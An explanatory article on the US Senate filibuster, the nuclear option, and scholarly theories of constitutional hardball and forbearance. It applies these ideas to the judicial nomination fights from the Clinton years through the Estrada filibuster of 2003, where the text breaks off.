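# Constitutional hardball and the breakdown of mutual restraint over procedural vetoes

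## The Senate filibuster and the two kinds of restraint that kept it in place

The filibuster is a way of blocking a vote in the United States Senate by refusing to let debate end. The Senate, the smaller of the two chambers of Congress, has 100 members and must approve federal laws and the president's choices of judges and senior officials. For most bills, 60 senators must agree to end debate before the Senate can vote on the bill, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. A simple majority could abolish this requirement within days.

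The filibuster has lasted because, for a long time, the minority did not block everything it could have blocked and the majority did not remove a veto it had the votes to remove. Both habits broke down over nominations between 2003 and 2017, but the filibuster against legislation was still in place in December 2026. Scholars use the term "constitutional hardball" for lawful or arguably lawful conduct that breaks such habits, violating a settled unwritten understanding in order to win or keep power.

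### How 41 senators stop a bill

Neither the Constitution nor any Senate rule creates the filibuster. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* treats as filibustering any delaying tactic that blocks a measure by keeping it from a vote, and traces the practice to a gap in the rules. A senator who has the floor may usually speak indefinitely, and no motion allows a simple majority to end debate and pass the bill. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that the gap opened after 1806, when a rule change eliminated the procedure for ending debate by simple majority.

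By the 1850s senators were blocking bills with long speeches often enough that the tactic had a name, "filibuster," taken from a word for pirates. The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* dates the first formal remedy to 1917, when senators adopted Rule XXII, which let them end debate by a vote called cloture. Cloture at first required two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1975 the Senate lowered the requirement to three-fifths of all its members, which is 60 when there is no more than one vacancy.

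To seek cloture, sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it on the second day of session after they present it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a senator's absence hurts the motion as much as a vote against it, so a bill's supporters need 60 senators to vote in favor, while its opponents need not show up. If the motion passes, up to 30 more hours of consideration may follow. Most bills can go through this process twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. In an example from the Service's guide, a minority too small to defeat cloture still delays the final vote until the fifteenth calendar day.

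A senator can filibuster without giving a marathon speech like the famous one by Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, who held the floor for more than 24 hours against the Civil Rights Act of 1957. The senator can instead tell the party leaders that he or she will object if a bill comes up, which is called a hold. A majority leader who lacks 60 votes, or who has them but cannot spare the two weeks, will often not bring the bill up.

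The 41 senators cannot pass anything on their own. A bill still needs a majority of those voting, and if no bill passes, existing law stays as it is. This makes the filibuster a procedural veto, which is a power to stop a decision by procedure without the power to decide what happens instead. The minority can use it to bargain, and sponsors often accept amendments they dislike to avoid a filibuster. But sponsors may also drop the bill, which leaves the minority with only the status quo.

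### How 51 senators can remove the veto

The 60-vote rule is hard to amend formally. Ending debate on a proposal to change the Senate's written rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting (67 if all 100 vote), which is harder than ending debate on a bill. But a simple majority can use the nuclear option, voting to set a new precedent that changes how a rule is applied without changing its wording.

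The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes the maneuver in detail. Suppose the majority party has 53 senators, all willing to use it.

1. The majority leader calls a cloture vote and loses it, 52 to 48. The leader votes "no" despite wanting cloture, because only a senator on the winning side may ask the Senate to vote again.
2. The leader moves to reconsider the lost vote. Senators cannot debate this motion, so they cannot filibuster it, and a simple majority agrees to it. The Senate now stands just short of a second cloture vote, which is not open to debate either.
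3. At that moment the leader raises a point of order, a formal claim about what the rules require. The claim is that this kind of business needs only a simple majority for cloture.
4. The presiding officer, or chair, rejects the claim, since under the rule and the existing precedents the number is 60.
5. The leader appeals to the full Senate against the ruling.
6. The Senate votes on whether the chair's decision shall stand. The 53 vote "no", and their vote becomes the new precedent.
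7. The second cloture vote takes place, and 53 votes are now enough.

The maneuver depends on the lost vote at the start. Senators can normally debate an appeal, so the minority could filibuster it and the majority would again need 60 votes. But an appeal that falls between two undebatable questions is also undebatable. The majority also needs the chair to rule against it, because otherwise there would be no ruling to overturn. Desjardins (2025), in *A Senate rules change flying under the radar*, compares this to "setting up the bowling pins in order to knock them down."

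Democrats used the maneuver in 2013 for most nominations and Republicans in 2017 for the Supreme Court; Republicans used it again in 2025 so that the Senate could confirm most executive nominees in groups. In December 2026 the thresholds were these:

| Business before the Senate | Votes needed to end debate | Can 41 senators block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most legislation | 60 | Yes |
| Changes to the Senate's written rules | Two-thirds of those voting (up to 67) | Yes |
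| Executive nominees | Simple majority, since 2013 | No |
| Judges | Simple majority, since 2013 (Supreme Court since 2017) | No |
| Budget reconciliation bills | No cloture needed: a 20-hour limit on debate applies | No |

The Budget Act of 1974 exempts reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, from the filibuster, but the exemption has limits. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to content that does not belong in such a bill, and setting the objection aside takes a three-fifths majority (Smith, 2010, *The Senate Syndrome*).

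The same seven steps would work on an ordinary bill as well as on a nomination. Greene (2026) observes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that the 56 seats Democrats will hold from January 2027 are too few to end a filibuster but enough to override the Senate's rules. The majority can therefore abolish the filibuster even when it lacks the votes to end one, so the minority keeps its veto only as long as the majority permits it.

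A party can hold a Senate majority and still lack 51 senators willing to end the legislative filibuster. President Donald Trump wanted Senate Republicans to end it to pass a voter ID bill, but the Republican majority leader, John Thune, repeatedly said that he did not have the votes. By August 2026, some senators were putting their positions in writing, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026).

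### Restraint on use

The minority's side of the arrangement is to restrain its use of the veto, blocking only some of what it could block. Senate minorities showed a fair amount of this restraint for much of the twentieth century. Opponents of a bill did not always filibuster it, and senators passed many important laws by fairly narrow majorities. *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975* (Wawro 2010) reports an average of 2.4 filibusters per two-year Congress in the decade before the cloture rule and 4.6 in the decade after it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The number began to climb sharply only in the 1960s.

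One explanation for senators' restraint is custom. Matthews's mid-century study *The Folkways of the United States Senate* described a chamber with "unwritten but generally accepted and informally enforced norms of conduct." Wawro draws on Matthews's work for the view that norms of reciprocity and loyalty to the institution kept most senators from filibustering widely.

Courtesy was only part of what limited filibusters. Filibustering used to be hard work, and a determined majority could wear the speakers down by sitting through the speeches. Sponsors also gathered larger coalitions in advance, which left opponents little to gain by obstructing. Opponents of civil rights showed hardly any restraint on that subject, filibustering bill after bill, beginning with an anti-lynching bill in 1922. Wawro cites a count of 16 measures that filibusters killed between 1917 and 1975 even though the House,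 the Senate and the president all appeared to support them.

Still, self-interest does not seem to explain all of this restraint. Retiring senators are a useful test because they have little reason to fear later retaliation from colleagues. *Rational Behavior or the Norm of Cooperation* (2004) examined filibustering among retiring senators from 1975 to 1993 and found only limited support for a narrowly self-interested model.

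Whatever had kept filibusters rare lost its effect. Senators filed about ten cloture motions per decade from the 1920s through the 1950s and 28 in the 1960s. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Action on Cloture Motions* lists 23 for 1977–78 alone, 54 for 1987–88 and 139 for 2007–08. Cloture motions are an imperfect measure of filibusters, since leaders also file them to manage the schedule or to keep unrelated amendments off a bill. But objections to unanimous consent requests also suggest that restraint had weakened. The Senate runs most of its routine business by unanimous consent, so one objection is enough to stop a request. Smith found that in 2007–08 objections to the majority's requests averaged more than one for every day the Senate met.

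### Restraint on abolition

The majority exercises restraint on abolition when it keeps a veto that it has the votes to remove. This restraint is harder to see because it is the absence of an action, but it is occasionally visible in a roll call.

In 1969 Vice President Hubert Humphrey, presiding over the Senate, ruled that a simple majority could end debate on a change to the rules at the start of a new Congress. Senators voted 51 to 47 to end the debate, then voted 53 to 45 to reverse Humphrey's ruling. Several senators had therefore voted to end the debate but refused to let a simple majority do it. In 1975 a majority established such a precedent, but the Senate then reversed it as part of a compromise. Reformers got a lower threshold of 60 votes for most business, and conservatives kept the two-thirds requirement for rules changes so that, in Smith's account, they would not have to fear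 another reform soon.

Senators also show restraint less visibly, in ordinary business. After cloture, amendments must be relevant to the bill, but a simple majority can overturn a ruling that an amendment is not. The Congressional Research Service reports that senators who may have liked such an amendment have voted to uphold the ruling because they wanted the cloture rule to keep working. They expected to need the rule later.

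### Why each restraint depends on the other

Heavy use of the veto gives the majority a reason to abolish it. A majority can tolerate losing a handful of bills a year in order to keep the veto for its own next spell out of power, but it has much less reason to do so when the minority blocks nearly its whole program. Robert Byrd (2010), in *Examining the Filibuster*, made this point after more than fifty years in the Senate, where he had led both a majority and a minority. He wanted senators to filibuster only in "the most extraordinary circumstances" and warned that abuse "can invite draconian measures." Some Democrats were reasoning the same way in 2026. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who ran unsuccessfully for the party's Senate leadership that December, urged colleagues to discuss, as Mesa reports, "what level of obstruction would warrant reforming" the rule.

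The minority's restraint also depends on the majority's. Letting one bill pass in order to save the filibuster for a worse one makes sense only if the filibuster is likely to survive. A minority that expects to lose it regardless may as well block what it can in the time left. Threats to limit debate have drawn this kind of response from early on. When Henry Clay threatened in 1841 to change the rules to get a national bank bill through, other senators promised even longer filibusters, and one told Clay to arrange lodgings for the entire winter.

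Each side can also abandon restraint merely because it expects the other to do so. Smith describes a Senate in which the majority restricts debate and amendments because it assumes the minority will obstruct, and the minority obstructs because it assumes the majority will shut it out. Most of those restrictions stop well short of abolishing the filibuster, but the same reasoning applies to abolition. A majority that believes its opponents will abolish the filibuster when they take power doesn't expect to be able to use it later, so it loses its best selfish reason to keep it now.

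Byrd argued for patience on the grounds that today's majority will be tomorrow's minority. Political scientists disagree about how much that foresight restrains majorities. In a Niskanen Center discussion of their books on the subject, James Wallner argues that the minority's threats to retaliate can deter a majority from changing the rules, which would make the filibuster safest when the minority can credibly threaten to make the Senate miserable. Molly Reynolds finds that parties follow their electoral and policy preferences, which would make it safest when the majority has no bill that it badly wants and could pass with 51 votes.

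## What constitutional hardball and forbearance mean

The term "constitutional hardball" describes conduct such as overusing a veto or abolishing one, which senators can defend by saying that the rules allow it. *Constitutional Hardball* (Tushnet, 2004) took the metaphor from baseball, where a pitcher may throw close to a batter to frighten him without trying to hit him. The paper's examples did not clearly break any law, but they left the other side feeling cheated. They were the impeachment of President Bill Clinton, the filibusters that Senate Democrats mounted against President George W. Bush's judicial nominees in 2002 and 2003, and Republican plans in Colorado and Texas to redraw congressional districts in the middle of a decade, when the custom was to do it only at the start.

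### Tushnet's three conditions

A move must be legally defensible to count as hardball, but Tushnet's wording varies on how defensible it must be. One summary of the article places the conduct within existing constitutional doctrine "without much question," while another allows moves that are "only barely" defensible. The looser version suits the Senate better because people disagree about whether the nuclear option is a proper use of the Senate's rules. Courts will rarely step in under either version. Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, point out that this worsens the sense of foul play because the losers have nowhere to appeal.

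The move must also conflict with what Tushnet calls "pre-constitutional understandings," the assumptions that go without saying in a working government. Fishkin and Pozen make this more precise with the idea of a constitutional convention, an unwritten norm that officials have developed among themselves and regularly follow out of a sense of obligation. Courts do not enforce conventions, but officials who breach them can expect disapproval and political punishment.

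The sense of obligation matters because people do many things regularly without feeling obliged to. Whittington, in *The Role of Norms in Our Constitutional Order*, notes that recent presidents have mostly chosen Supreme Court nominees who were sitting or former judges with degrees from Harvard or Yale. A president who picked someone else might be making a mistake but would not be abusing the office. Whittington thinks the same is true of the bipartisan majorities that passed most major laws in the mid-twentieth century. Legislators needed votes from the other party to get past a filibuster or a veto, and the parties' views overlapped, but it is not clear that anyone thought a party-line vote was shameful.

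Finally, the players must see the stakes as very high. Tushnet has in mind control of the national government as a whole. The players believe they are "playing for keeps" and that defeat would set back their cause badly, perhaps permanently.

This last condition is tied to Tushnet's explanation of when hardball breaks out. Politicians usually work within a set of deep institutional arrangements, which Tushnet calls a constitutional order. They turn to hardball when they see a chance to replace that order with a lasting new one, because the old understandings then stand in the way of a very large gain. Tushnet treats the events around *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court first struck down part of an act of Congress, as an early episode of hardball.

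The explanation fits a fight over one appeals-court seat less well than it fits a redistricting plan that could secure a House majority for years. Fishkin and Pozen drop the condition about stakes and count a move as hardball if it violates or strains a convention "for partisan ends," or if it tries to shift a settled understanding of the Constitution in an unusually aggressive or self-entrenching way.

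### Forbearance and mutual toleration

Political scientists who study how democracies fail have described much the same behavior. In *How Democracies Die* (2018) and "The Crisis of American Democracy" (*American Educator*, 2020), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that a written constitution depends on two unwritten norms. Mutual toleration means accepting that one's rivals are loyal citizens with an equal right to govern if they win. Forbearance means choosing not to use a legal power to its full extent.

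Levitsky and Ziblatt give examples of how much damage American officials could do lawfully. A president whose party controls Congress could enlarge the Supreme Court and fill the new seats with allies. Congress can refuse to fund the government, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a cabinet. The House can impeach a president on almost any grounds, because there is little agreement on what the Constitution means by "high crimes and misdemeanors." Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that the system works only because officials mostly refrain from using these powers.

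Levitsky and Ziblatt use Tushnet's term "constitutional hardball" for politics without forbearance, in which officials follow the letter of the law while defeating its spirit. They suggest that mutual toleration breaks down first. Once politicians regard their rivals as enemies or as a threat to the country's existence, almost any means of stopping them begins to look justified, and they abandon forbearance too.

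The minority's and the majority's restraint over the filibuster are both forbearance in this sense. But an official can use a power to the full without playing hardball, as a majority does when it passes every bill it has the votes for. Nobody expects it to pass fewer, and Tushnet's condition about settled understandings distinguishes this from hardball.

Relying on the "spirit of the law" can also make the definition of forbearance too strict. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, imagines all the senators voting to abolish the filibuster because they agree that it serves the country badly. The Senate exists to slow down simple majorities, so the vote arguably violates its spirit. Levitsky and Ziblatt would then have to call it a failure of forbearance, although it is hard to see how a unanimous vote would endanger democracy.

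Ingham thinks it does not help to define forbearance as respect for informal norms instead. By convention, the British monarch appoints a prime minister who can command a majority in the House of Commons, though the monarch's formal power is wider. If monarchs stopped following this convention and nobody enforced it, Britain would no longer be a democracy. Saying that the Crown's forbearance keeps British democracy stable therefore explains little, a bit like saying that a marriage lasts because the couple do not divorce.

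Ingham's own proposal is that officials forbear when they avoid acts of "uncertain legitimacy." These are acts that do comply with democracy's rules, written and unwritten, but that people do not widely recognize as complying. The harm from such acts comes through their effect on citizens' trust in one another:

1. Citizens can stop a president who cancels an election only if many of them resist at once, and most will resist only if they expect others to join in.
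2. An official does something lawful but disputed. Some citizens accept it because they sincerely think it is within the rules, and others protest because they sincerely think it is not.
3. Each group suspects the other of caring only about its own party.
4. Everyone now expects fewer allies in a real emergency, and so becomes less willing to act in one.

This is a theory, and Ingham suggests survey experiments that could test it. If it is right, it matters how a majority abolishes the filibuster, as well as whether it does. A repeal would cause this kind of damage if many people regarded the maneuver as cheating, even a lawful one, but not if nearly everyone accepted it as proper. Ingham adds that even a damaging repeal might help democracy overall if it ended gridlock that had been feeding support for antidemocratic politicians.

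### Illegality, tough politics and beanball

Hardball is at least arguably lawful, so defying a court order or falsifying a vote count doesn't qualify. The line between hardball and ordinary tough politics is less clear. Fishkin and Pozen reserve the word "constitutional" for moves that disturb the practices by which the parties and branches of government deal with one another. A party can run vicious campaigns and refuse every compromise without disturbing those practices.

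A move also isn't hardball just because it seeks a large constitutional change. As an example of Democratic hardball, the law professor David Bernstein cited a 2014 vote by Senate Democrats for a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's decision on corporate political spending. Fishkin and Pozen reply in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* that proposing an amendment is "the epitome of playing by the rules."

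At the other extreme, Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, argues that some tactics are too destructive to call "hardball." A beanball is a pitch aimed at the batter's head, and umpires eject pitchers for throwing one. Shugerman applies the word to "fundamentally antidemocratic" tactics, which are meant to stop opponents from competing at all. The main example is voter suppression, in which officials write voting rules or purge voter rolls so that fewer of the other party's supporters can vote. Shugerman also includes extreme gerrymandering and the partisan abuse of the Justice Department.

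Beanball has to be distinguished from hardball by its effect on the other side's ability to compete. Although the baseball comparison suggests that only beanball breaks the rules, the law does not divide the cases that way. The Supreme Court upheld, by 5 to 4, a method of purging voter rolls that Shugerman condemns. Fishkin and Pozen accept that the effect on competition matters a great deal, but they doubt that anyone can draw a bright line and would treat beanball as an especially bad kind of hardball. They compare a majority that abandons the blue slip, the custom that lets home-state senators block certain nominees by withholding a form, with officials who purge voters by carelessly matching names and birthdays. Both break norms, but the purge takes away people's votes, whereas the blue slip's value to democracy was doubtful to begin with.

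Abolishing the filibuster does not look like beanball on this test. A minority that loses its veto over judges can still win the next election and confirm its own judges by simple majority. (A majority that then used its 51 votes to rig the election laws would be a different matter, but the beanball would be the law it passed.)

### Four tactics from the Senate

Tushnet's conditions are easy to state, and some Senate tactics still fit them awkwardly.

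| Tactic | Is it lawful? | Does it break a settled understanding? | Are the stakes very high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filibustering an appeals-court nominee | Yes | Disputed | Rarely for one seat, perhaps for many |
| Abolishing a filibuster by precedent | Arguably | Yes, at least the first time | Yes |
| Refusing any hearing to a Supreme Court nominee | Arguably | Probably | Yes |
| Withholding a blue slip | Yes | Not by itself | Rarely |

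Tushnet counted the filibusters of Bush's nominees as hardball. A single seat on an appeals court, one level below the Supreme Court, does not decide who controls the national government, so the label depends on treating the filibusters as a campaign to shape the courts for decades. It also depends on senators having shared an understanding that those who opposed a judge would vote no and let the majority decide. But Democrats had a precedent from 1968, when Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats used a filibuster to stop President Lyndon Johnson from promoting Justice Abe Fortas to chief justice.

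The nuclear option fits the definition of constitutional hardball better. It relies on the Senate's power to interpret its own rules, so it is at least arguably lawful. But it breaks the understanding that senators change the cloture rule through the procedure for amending rules. Much more than one appointment is at stake, since the new precedent covers every later nominee of the same kind. The second use is easier to defend than the first, however, because Republicans could point to what Democrats had done in 2013 when they extended the precedent to the Supreme Court in 2017.

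In March 2016 President Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland to the Supreme Court, and Senate Republicans refused to hold a hearing. The Constitution requires the Senate's "advice and consent" for the appointment but does not mention hearings. Fishkin and Pozen call the refusal a classic example of constitutional hardball. The seat had become vacant more than eleven months before the next president took office, but Republicans said that voters should decide who filled it by choosing that president. Shortly before the election, Senator John McCain promised that Republicans would unite against anyone Hillary Clinton nominated as president, though he partly took this back. His promise suggests that at least some Republicans cared more about controlling the seat than about the principle.

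A senator who withholds a blue slip is following a custom, so the act by itself breaks no understanding. Withholding the form for every nominee the other party sends is a failure of forbearance, but it is hardball only if senators had understood that they would use the form more sparingly. Ignoring the blue slip is a clearer case of hardball. Fishkin and Pozen say Senate Republicans played hardball when they abandoned or diluted the custom in 2017 and 2018.

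It is generally easier to accuse someone of hardball for ending a customary veto than for overusing it, because ending it takes one public act on a known date, while overuse builds up gradually. Senators also never agreed on how many filibusters or withheld forms would be too many.

### Why officials hold back

Officials may forbear because they believe they should. For Whittington, a practice is a norm partly because the people involved think it gives them a reason to act, apart from whatever else they might gain. The study of filibustering by retiring senators suggests that some senators do feel this way. Conviction is hard to observe, however, because a senator who forbears on principle and one who fears retaliation behave alike until retaliation becomes unlikely. A norm that rests on conviction may also disappear as new officials replace those who share the conviction.

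Restraint based on expected reciprocity requires less virtue. Ingham notes that fair elections are a defeated party's safest route back to power, so even a politician who cares only about power has a reason not to weaken the rules that keep elections fair. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that to accept losing, parties must believe that defeat today will not ruin them and that they have a reasonable chance of winning later. A majority that expects to lose power someday has the same kind of reason to keep the filibuster. Helmke and Paine (2022) describe how this restraint can break down when an institution comes to favor one party. That party then has an incentive to abandon forbearance there or to use its advantage to capture other institutions.

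Punishment can also come from third parties. Whittington recalls that when some Republicans wanted Ulysses S. Grant to break a tradition going back to George Washington and run again after two terms as president, several of the party's state conventions passed resolutions against a third term. When President Andrew Johnson turned ceremonial visits into partisan rallies in 1866, local officials stopped appearing on stage with him. Politicians enforced the norm in both cases. Whittington doubts that voters can do the job alone, because the public has little stake in many of these norms or knows little about them. Cloture procedure is probably one of these norms.

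The law professor Ashraf Ahmed thinks strategic explanations leave out most of what norms do. In *A Theory of Constitutional Norms*, he distinguishes conventions that coordinate people, such as driving on the right, from constitutive conventions, which give an abstract value a concrete form. Etiquette, for example, turns politeness into acts such as shaking hands. On this theory, constitutional norms are always constitutive, though some also help officials coordinate. The phrase "advice and consent" does not specify how senators should advise or when they should consent, and the blue slip is one way to turn the phrase into a practice.

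Ahmed concludes from this that norms have three features. They are normative, meaning that officials feel bound to respect them. They are contingent, because they arise and survive only under certain political conditions. They are arbitrary, because a different practice could have carried out the same principle. For example, the Senate could give home-state senators a say over judges in many ways, or give them none, and still perform its advice-and-consent role.

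The theory helps explain why senators argue about the filibuster as if the nature of the Senate were at stake. A senator who has learned that the job includes extended debate and bargaining with the minority will see abolition as an attack on the institution, regardless of its effect on the vote count. The theory also explains why simple coordination is a poor model for restraint over vetoes. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, no one gains by deviating alone, but a majority that abolishes a veto on its own can confirm its judges. The theory is less able to explain why senators would keep to their role when doing so means giving up more. They would still need either conviction or an expectation of getting something in return.

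### Which years count as the baseline

All of this requires people to be able to tell what the settled understanding was, and their answer depends on how far back they look and how broadly they describe the practice. The law professor Josh Chafetz made this argument about judicial confirmations in a 2017 article, which Fishkin and Pozen cite for the point that claims of "unprecedented" conduct are malleable.

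The Garland case shows the difficulty. Levitsky and Ziblatt say that the refusal broke a norm 150 years old, because every president since 1866 who had a chance to fill a Supreme Court vacancy before the election of a successor eventually filled it. That claim rests on their choice of starting date. Robin Bradley Kar and Jason Mazzone look at the Court's whole history and conclude that the Senate had never before deliberately passed one president's appointment to an unknown successor, except where people at the time questioned the president's standing as the most recently elected one. Their conclusion depends on this exception, which may be reasonable. It excludes presidents who had inherited the office from a dead predecessor and those whose successor had already been elected.

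The Fortas fight is a difficult case for both counts. Chief Justice Earl Warren said in June 1968 that he would retire once the Senate confirmed a successor. A filibuster blocked Fortas's nomination that October, and Richard Nixon won the election in November and filled the seat. Observers suspected at the time that the leading Republican opponent had wanted to save the seat for Nixon. The only reason the episode does not count as a breach is that Warren had not yet left, so there was technically no vacancy.

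The breadth of the norm is just as open to argument. Ingham compares a rule that the Senate holds prompt hearings on Supreme Court nominees with one that covers nominees to all federal courts. Senators' earlier treatment of Supreme Court nominees was consistent with both rules, but Democrats had already denied hearings to some of Bush's lower-court nominees. If the norm was the broader rule, it may no longer have existed by 2016, in which case Republicans did not break it.

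Fishkin and Pozen deal with this by counting moves that "strain" a convention as well as moves that violate it. They borrow the reasoning from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who observed that participants may sincerely think they are applying the existing convention to a new situation. This is fair to the participants, but it counts a great many moves as hardball, since almost any new tactic strains some convention. Fishkin and Pozen insist that some readings of history are better than others. To decide who was playing hardball, they would look at earlier patterns of behavior, what each side said it was trying to do, and how knowledgeable observers reacted at the time.

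Whittington judges whether a norm survives by whether the people involved still think a breach is blameworthy. Members of the Electoral College pledge to vote for their party's presidential candidate, and a few have broken the pledge throughout American history, including seven in 2016. Most electors still believe they ought to keep it, so the norm can survive the exceptions. By the same reasoning, a few blocked nominees do not prove that senators had stopped believing nominees should get hearings. Enough exceptions do eventually end a norm, but Whittington offers no formula for when that happens.

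Ingham counts an act as a failure of forbearance if its legitimacy is in dispute. The Senate's refusal to consider Garland plainly meets that test, whether or not it broke a norm still in force. The drawback is that an opposition can create a dispute by complaining. Ingham says that ordinary citizens often judge whether an act was proper by whether the other party objected. That method works only if parties don't object to everything.

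The objection seriously weakens the claim that the filibusters of Bush's appeals-court nominees broke a clear rule, because senators had already filibustered Fortas's nomination. It weakens the accusation over Garland less, because Fortas received a hearing and a cloture vote and Garland received neither.

### Restraint that rested on excluding Black citizens

A more serious objection is that the restraint American politicians once practiced does not deserve admiration. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede the history behind this objection. After the Civil War, Southern Democrats saw Reconstruction, the effort to build a multiracial democracy in the South, as a threat to their existence, and they fought it with hardball and violence. The parties began to tolerate each other only after Republicans gave up on Reconstruction, and the norms of the twentieth century took hold among politicians who had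 removed racial equality from the agenda. Between 1885 and 1908, all eleven states of the former Confederacy passed measures such as poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Black turnout in the South fell from 61 percent in 1880 to 2 percent in 1912.

*How Democracies Die* nevertheless presents those norms as having protected democracy. *Reassessing American Democracy*, in the Michigan Law Review, objects that the United States before 1965 did not meet any working definition of democracy, since all of them include the right of all citizens to vote. Robin (2018), in *Democracy is Norm Erosion*, argues that people who defend norms as such cannot tell whether eroding a given norm would help or harm democracy. Robin also expects the same appeals to norms to be used against the left if a president like Bernie Sanders ever takes office with a sympathetic Congress.

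The filibusters against civil rights bills support the critics. Senate majorities could have removed the veto but left it in place. This was exactly what Levitsky and Ziblatt mean by forbearance, and it harmed Black Americans. Any favorable assessment of the mid-century Senate's restraint has to account for that harm.

Ziblatt told the Los Angeles Review of Books that democracy cannot succeed if people keep every norm they happen to have. He suggests thinking of mutual toleration and forbearance as more general "meta-norms" that shape conduct in many particular areas. So a person could value forbearance and still want the filibuster gone. But that leaves open what to do when the filibuster's defenders will not agree to its removal. The New Republic raised this problem in a review of *Tyranny of the Minority*, a later book in which Levitsky and Ziblatt call for democratic reforms to American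 institutions. According to the review, one party benefits from the system's undemocratic features, so reformers will have to play some partisan hardball to change them.

Ingham's version of forbearance handles this better because it makes restraint one consideration among several. Obama's program to protect immigrants from deportation if they had arrived as children was of disputed legality, which counted against it. It may still have been worth it if it did little harm to public trust and a lot of good for the people it protected. Fishkin and Pozen apply similar reasoning to voting. They think hardball is almost never justifiable when it takes the vote away from opponents, but may be especially easy to defend when it gives the vote to people who should have had it. In some disputes, the parties can also avoid this choice through what Pozen (2019) calls anti-hardball, which takes the disputed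 power away from both of them, for example by having a neutral body draw election districts.

Restraint grew out of exclusion, but that does not prove it needs exclusion to survive. The two parties still practiced a good deal of restraint for some time after the Voting Rights Act protected Black voters in the South in 1965, and Levitsky and Ziblatt date the serious unraveling to the 1990s. But as late as the 1970s, white Christians were evenly split between the parties, so party competition did not yet follow the country's racial and religious divisions. Those years are therefore weak evidence about whether restraint can last once the parties divide along those lines.

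## The escalation over judicial nominations, 2001 to 2017

When George W. Bush became president in January 2001, each party in the Senate already believed that the other had mistreated its nominees to the federal courts. Over the next sixteen years, Democrats filibustered Bush's appeals-court nominees, Republicans filibustered Barack Obama's, Democrats abolished the filibuster for most nominees, and Republicans abolished it for the Supreme Court. Each party described its actions as a response to the other's.

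Most of the conflict was over the appeals courts, also called circuit courts. Their judges serve for life, hear appeals from the federal trial courts, and review many decisions of federal agencies. The Supreme Court takes few cases, so an appeals court's ruling is usually final.

### Grievances from before 2001

Republicans remembered the defeat of Robert Bork, whom President Ronald Reagan nominated to the Supreme Court in 1987. The Democratic-controlled Senate rejected him by 58 votes to 42. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2017), the Republican leader Mitch McConnell said that senators began in that fight to judge nominees by their ideology instead of their credentials. He contrasted the fight over Bork with the votes to confirm President Bill Clinton's two Supreme Court nominees, Ruth Bader Ginsburg (96 to 3) and Stephen Breyer (87 to 9). Still, Bork had a hearing and a vote, and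 his opponents did not need a procedural veto because they had a majority.

Democrats remembered that during Clinton's last six years, when Republicans controlled the Senate, the Judiciary Committee, which screens judicial nominees, had not given many of his nominees a hearing. Rutkus (2006), in *Judicial Nominations by President Clinton During the 103rd-106th Congresses*, counted 34 appeals-court nominations in 1999 and 2000, of which the Senate confirmed 15. Sixteen of the others never had a hearing, though three of those reached the Senate only in late July 2000 or afterward. The sixteen included the nomination of Elena Kagan, who later became a Supreme Court justice. Clinton first nominated Helene White of Michigan in January 1997, and she was still waiting for a hearing when he left office four years later.

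Republicans answered in the Congressional Record that the Senate had confirmed 373 of Clinton's judges by October 2000, about as many per term as under Reagan and the first President Bush. Democrats complained in the Record (2000) that the Judiciary Committee had approved only three appeals-court nominees all year. Both claims can be true, because the Republican totals include trial judges, who make up most of the federal bench.

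Republicans showed restraint in one important case. Some of them wanted to filibuster Richard Paez and Marsha Berzon, two of Clinton's nominees to the appeals court for the western states, but their leaders refused. In March 2000 the Senate voted 85 to 14 and 86 to 13 to end debate, then confirmed both, though Paez had been waiting for a vote since January 1996. McConnell later said that most Republicans voted to end debate because they thought the nominees deserved a vote, and then voted against confirming them.

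### Democrats filibuster ten nominees, 2003 to 2004

Early in 2001, before Bush had nominated any judges, Senate Democrats discussed at a retreat how to treat his nominees. McConnell quotes a New York Times report that they saw "no obligation to confirm someone just because they are scholarly." Democrats gained control of the Senate that year when Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party. They then blocked some nominees in the Judiciary Committee, as Republicans had done under Clinton.

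Republicans regained the Senate majority in the 2002 elections, and with it control of the Judiciary Committee. Democrats could then block nominees only on the Senate floor, where they had too few votes to defeat them but enough to sustain a filibuster.

Senate Democrats began their filibusters with Miguel Estrada, a lawyer Bush had nominated to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal regulations. Confirmation Tales' *Senate Democrats Filibuster D.C. Circuit Nominee Miguel Estrada* describes nearly 100 hours of debate over a month. The majority leader, Bill Frist, asked seventeen times for unanimous consent to hold a vote, and Democrats refused each time. The first cloture vote, on March 6, 2003, got 55 of the 60 votes it needed.

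Frist tried six more times. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Nominee Ends Confirmation Battle* reports that support never rose above 55 votes, which came from all 51 Republicans and four Democrats. The seventh attempt failed 55 to 43 on July 30, and Estrada withdrew in September.

The Democrats' public case was partly about information and partly about Bush's choice of judges. Patrick Leahy of Vermont, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, said in the Congressional Record's *Withdrawal of the Estrada Nomination* that senators could not make an informed judgment about a lifetime appointment "if the White House stonewalls the Senate." Holland's *Judicial nominee pulls out after Senate battle* quotes Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts calling Estrada's withdrawal a "wakeup call" to a White House that expected the Senate to "rubber-stamp judicial nominees." Bush called Estrada's treatment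 "disgraceful."

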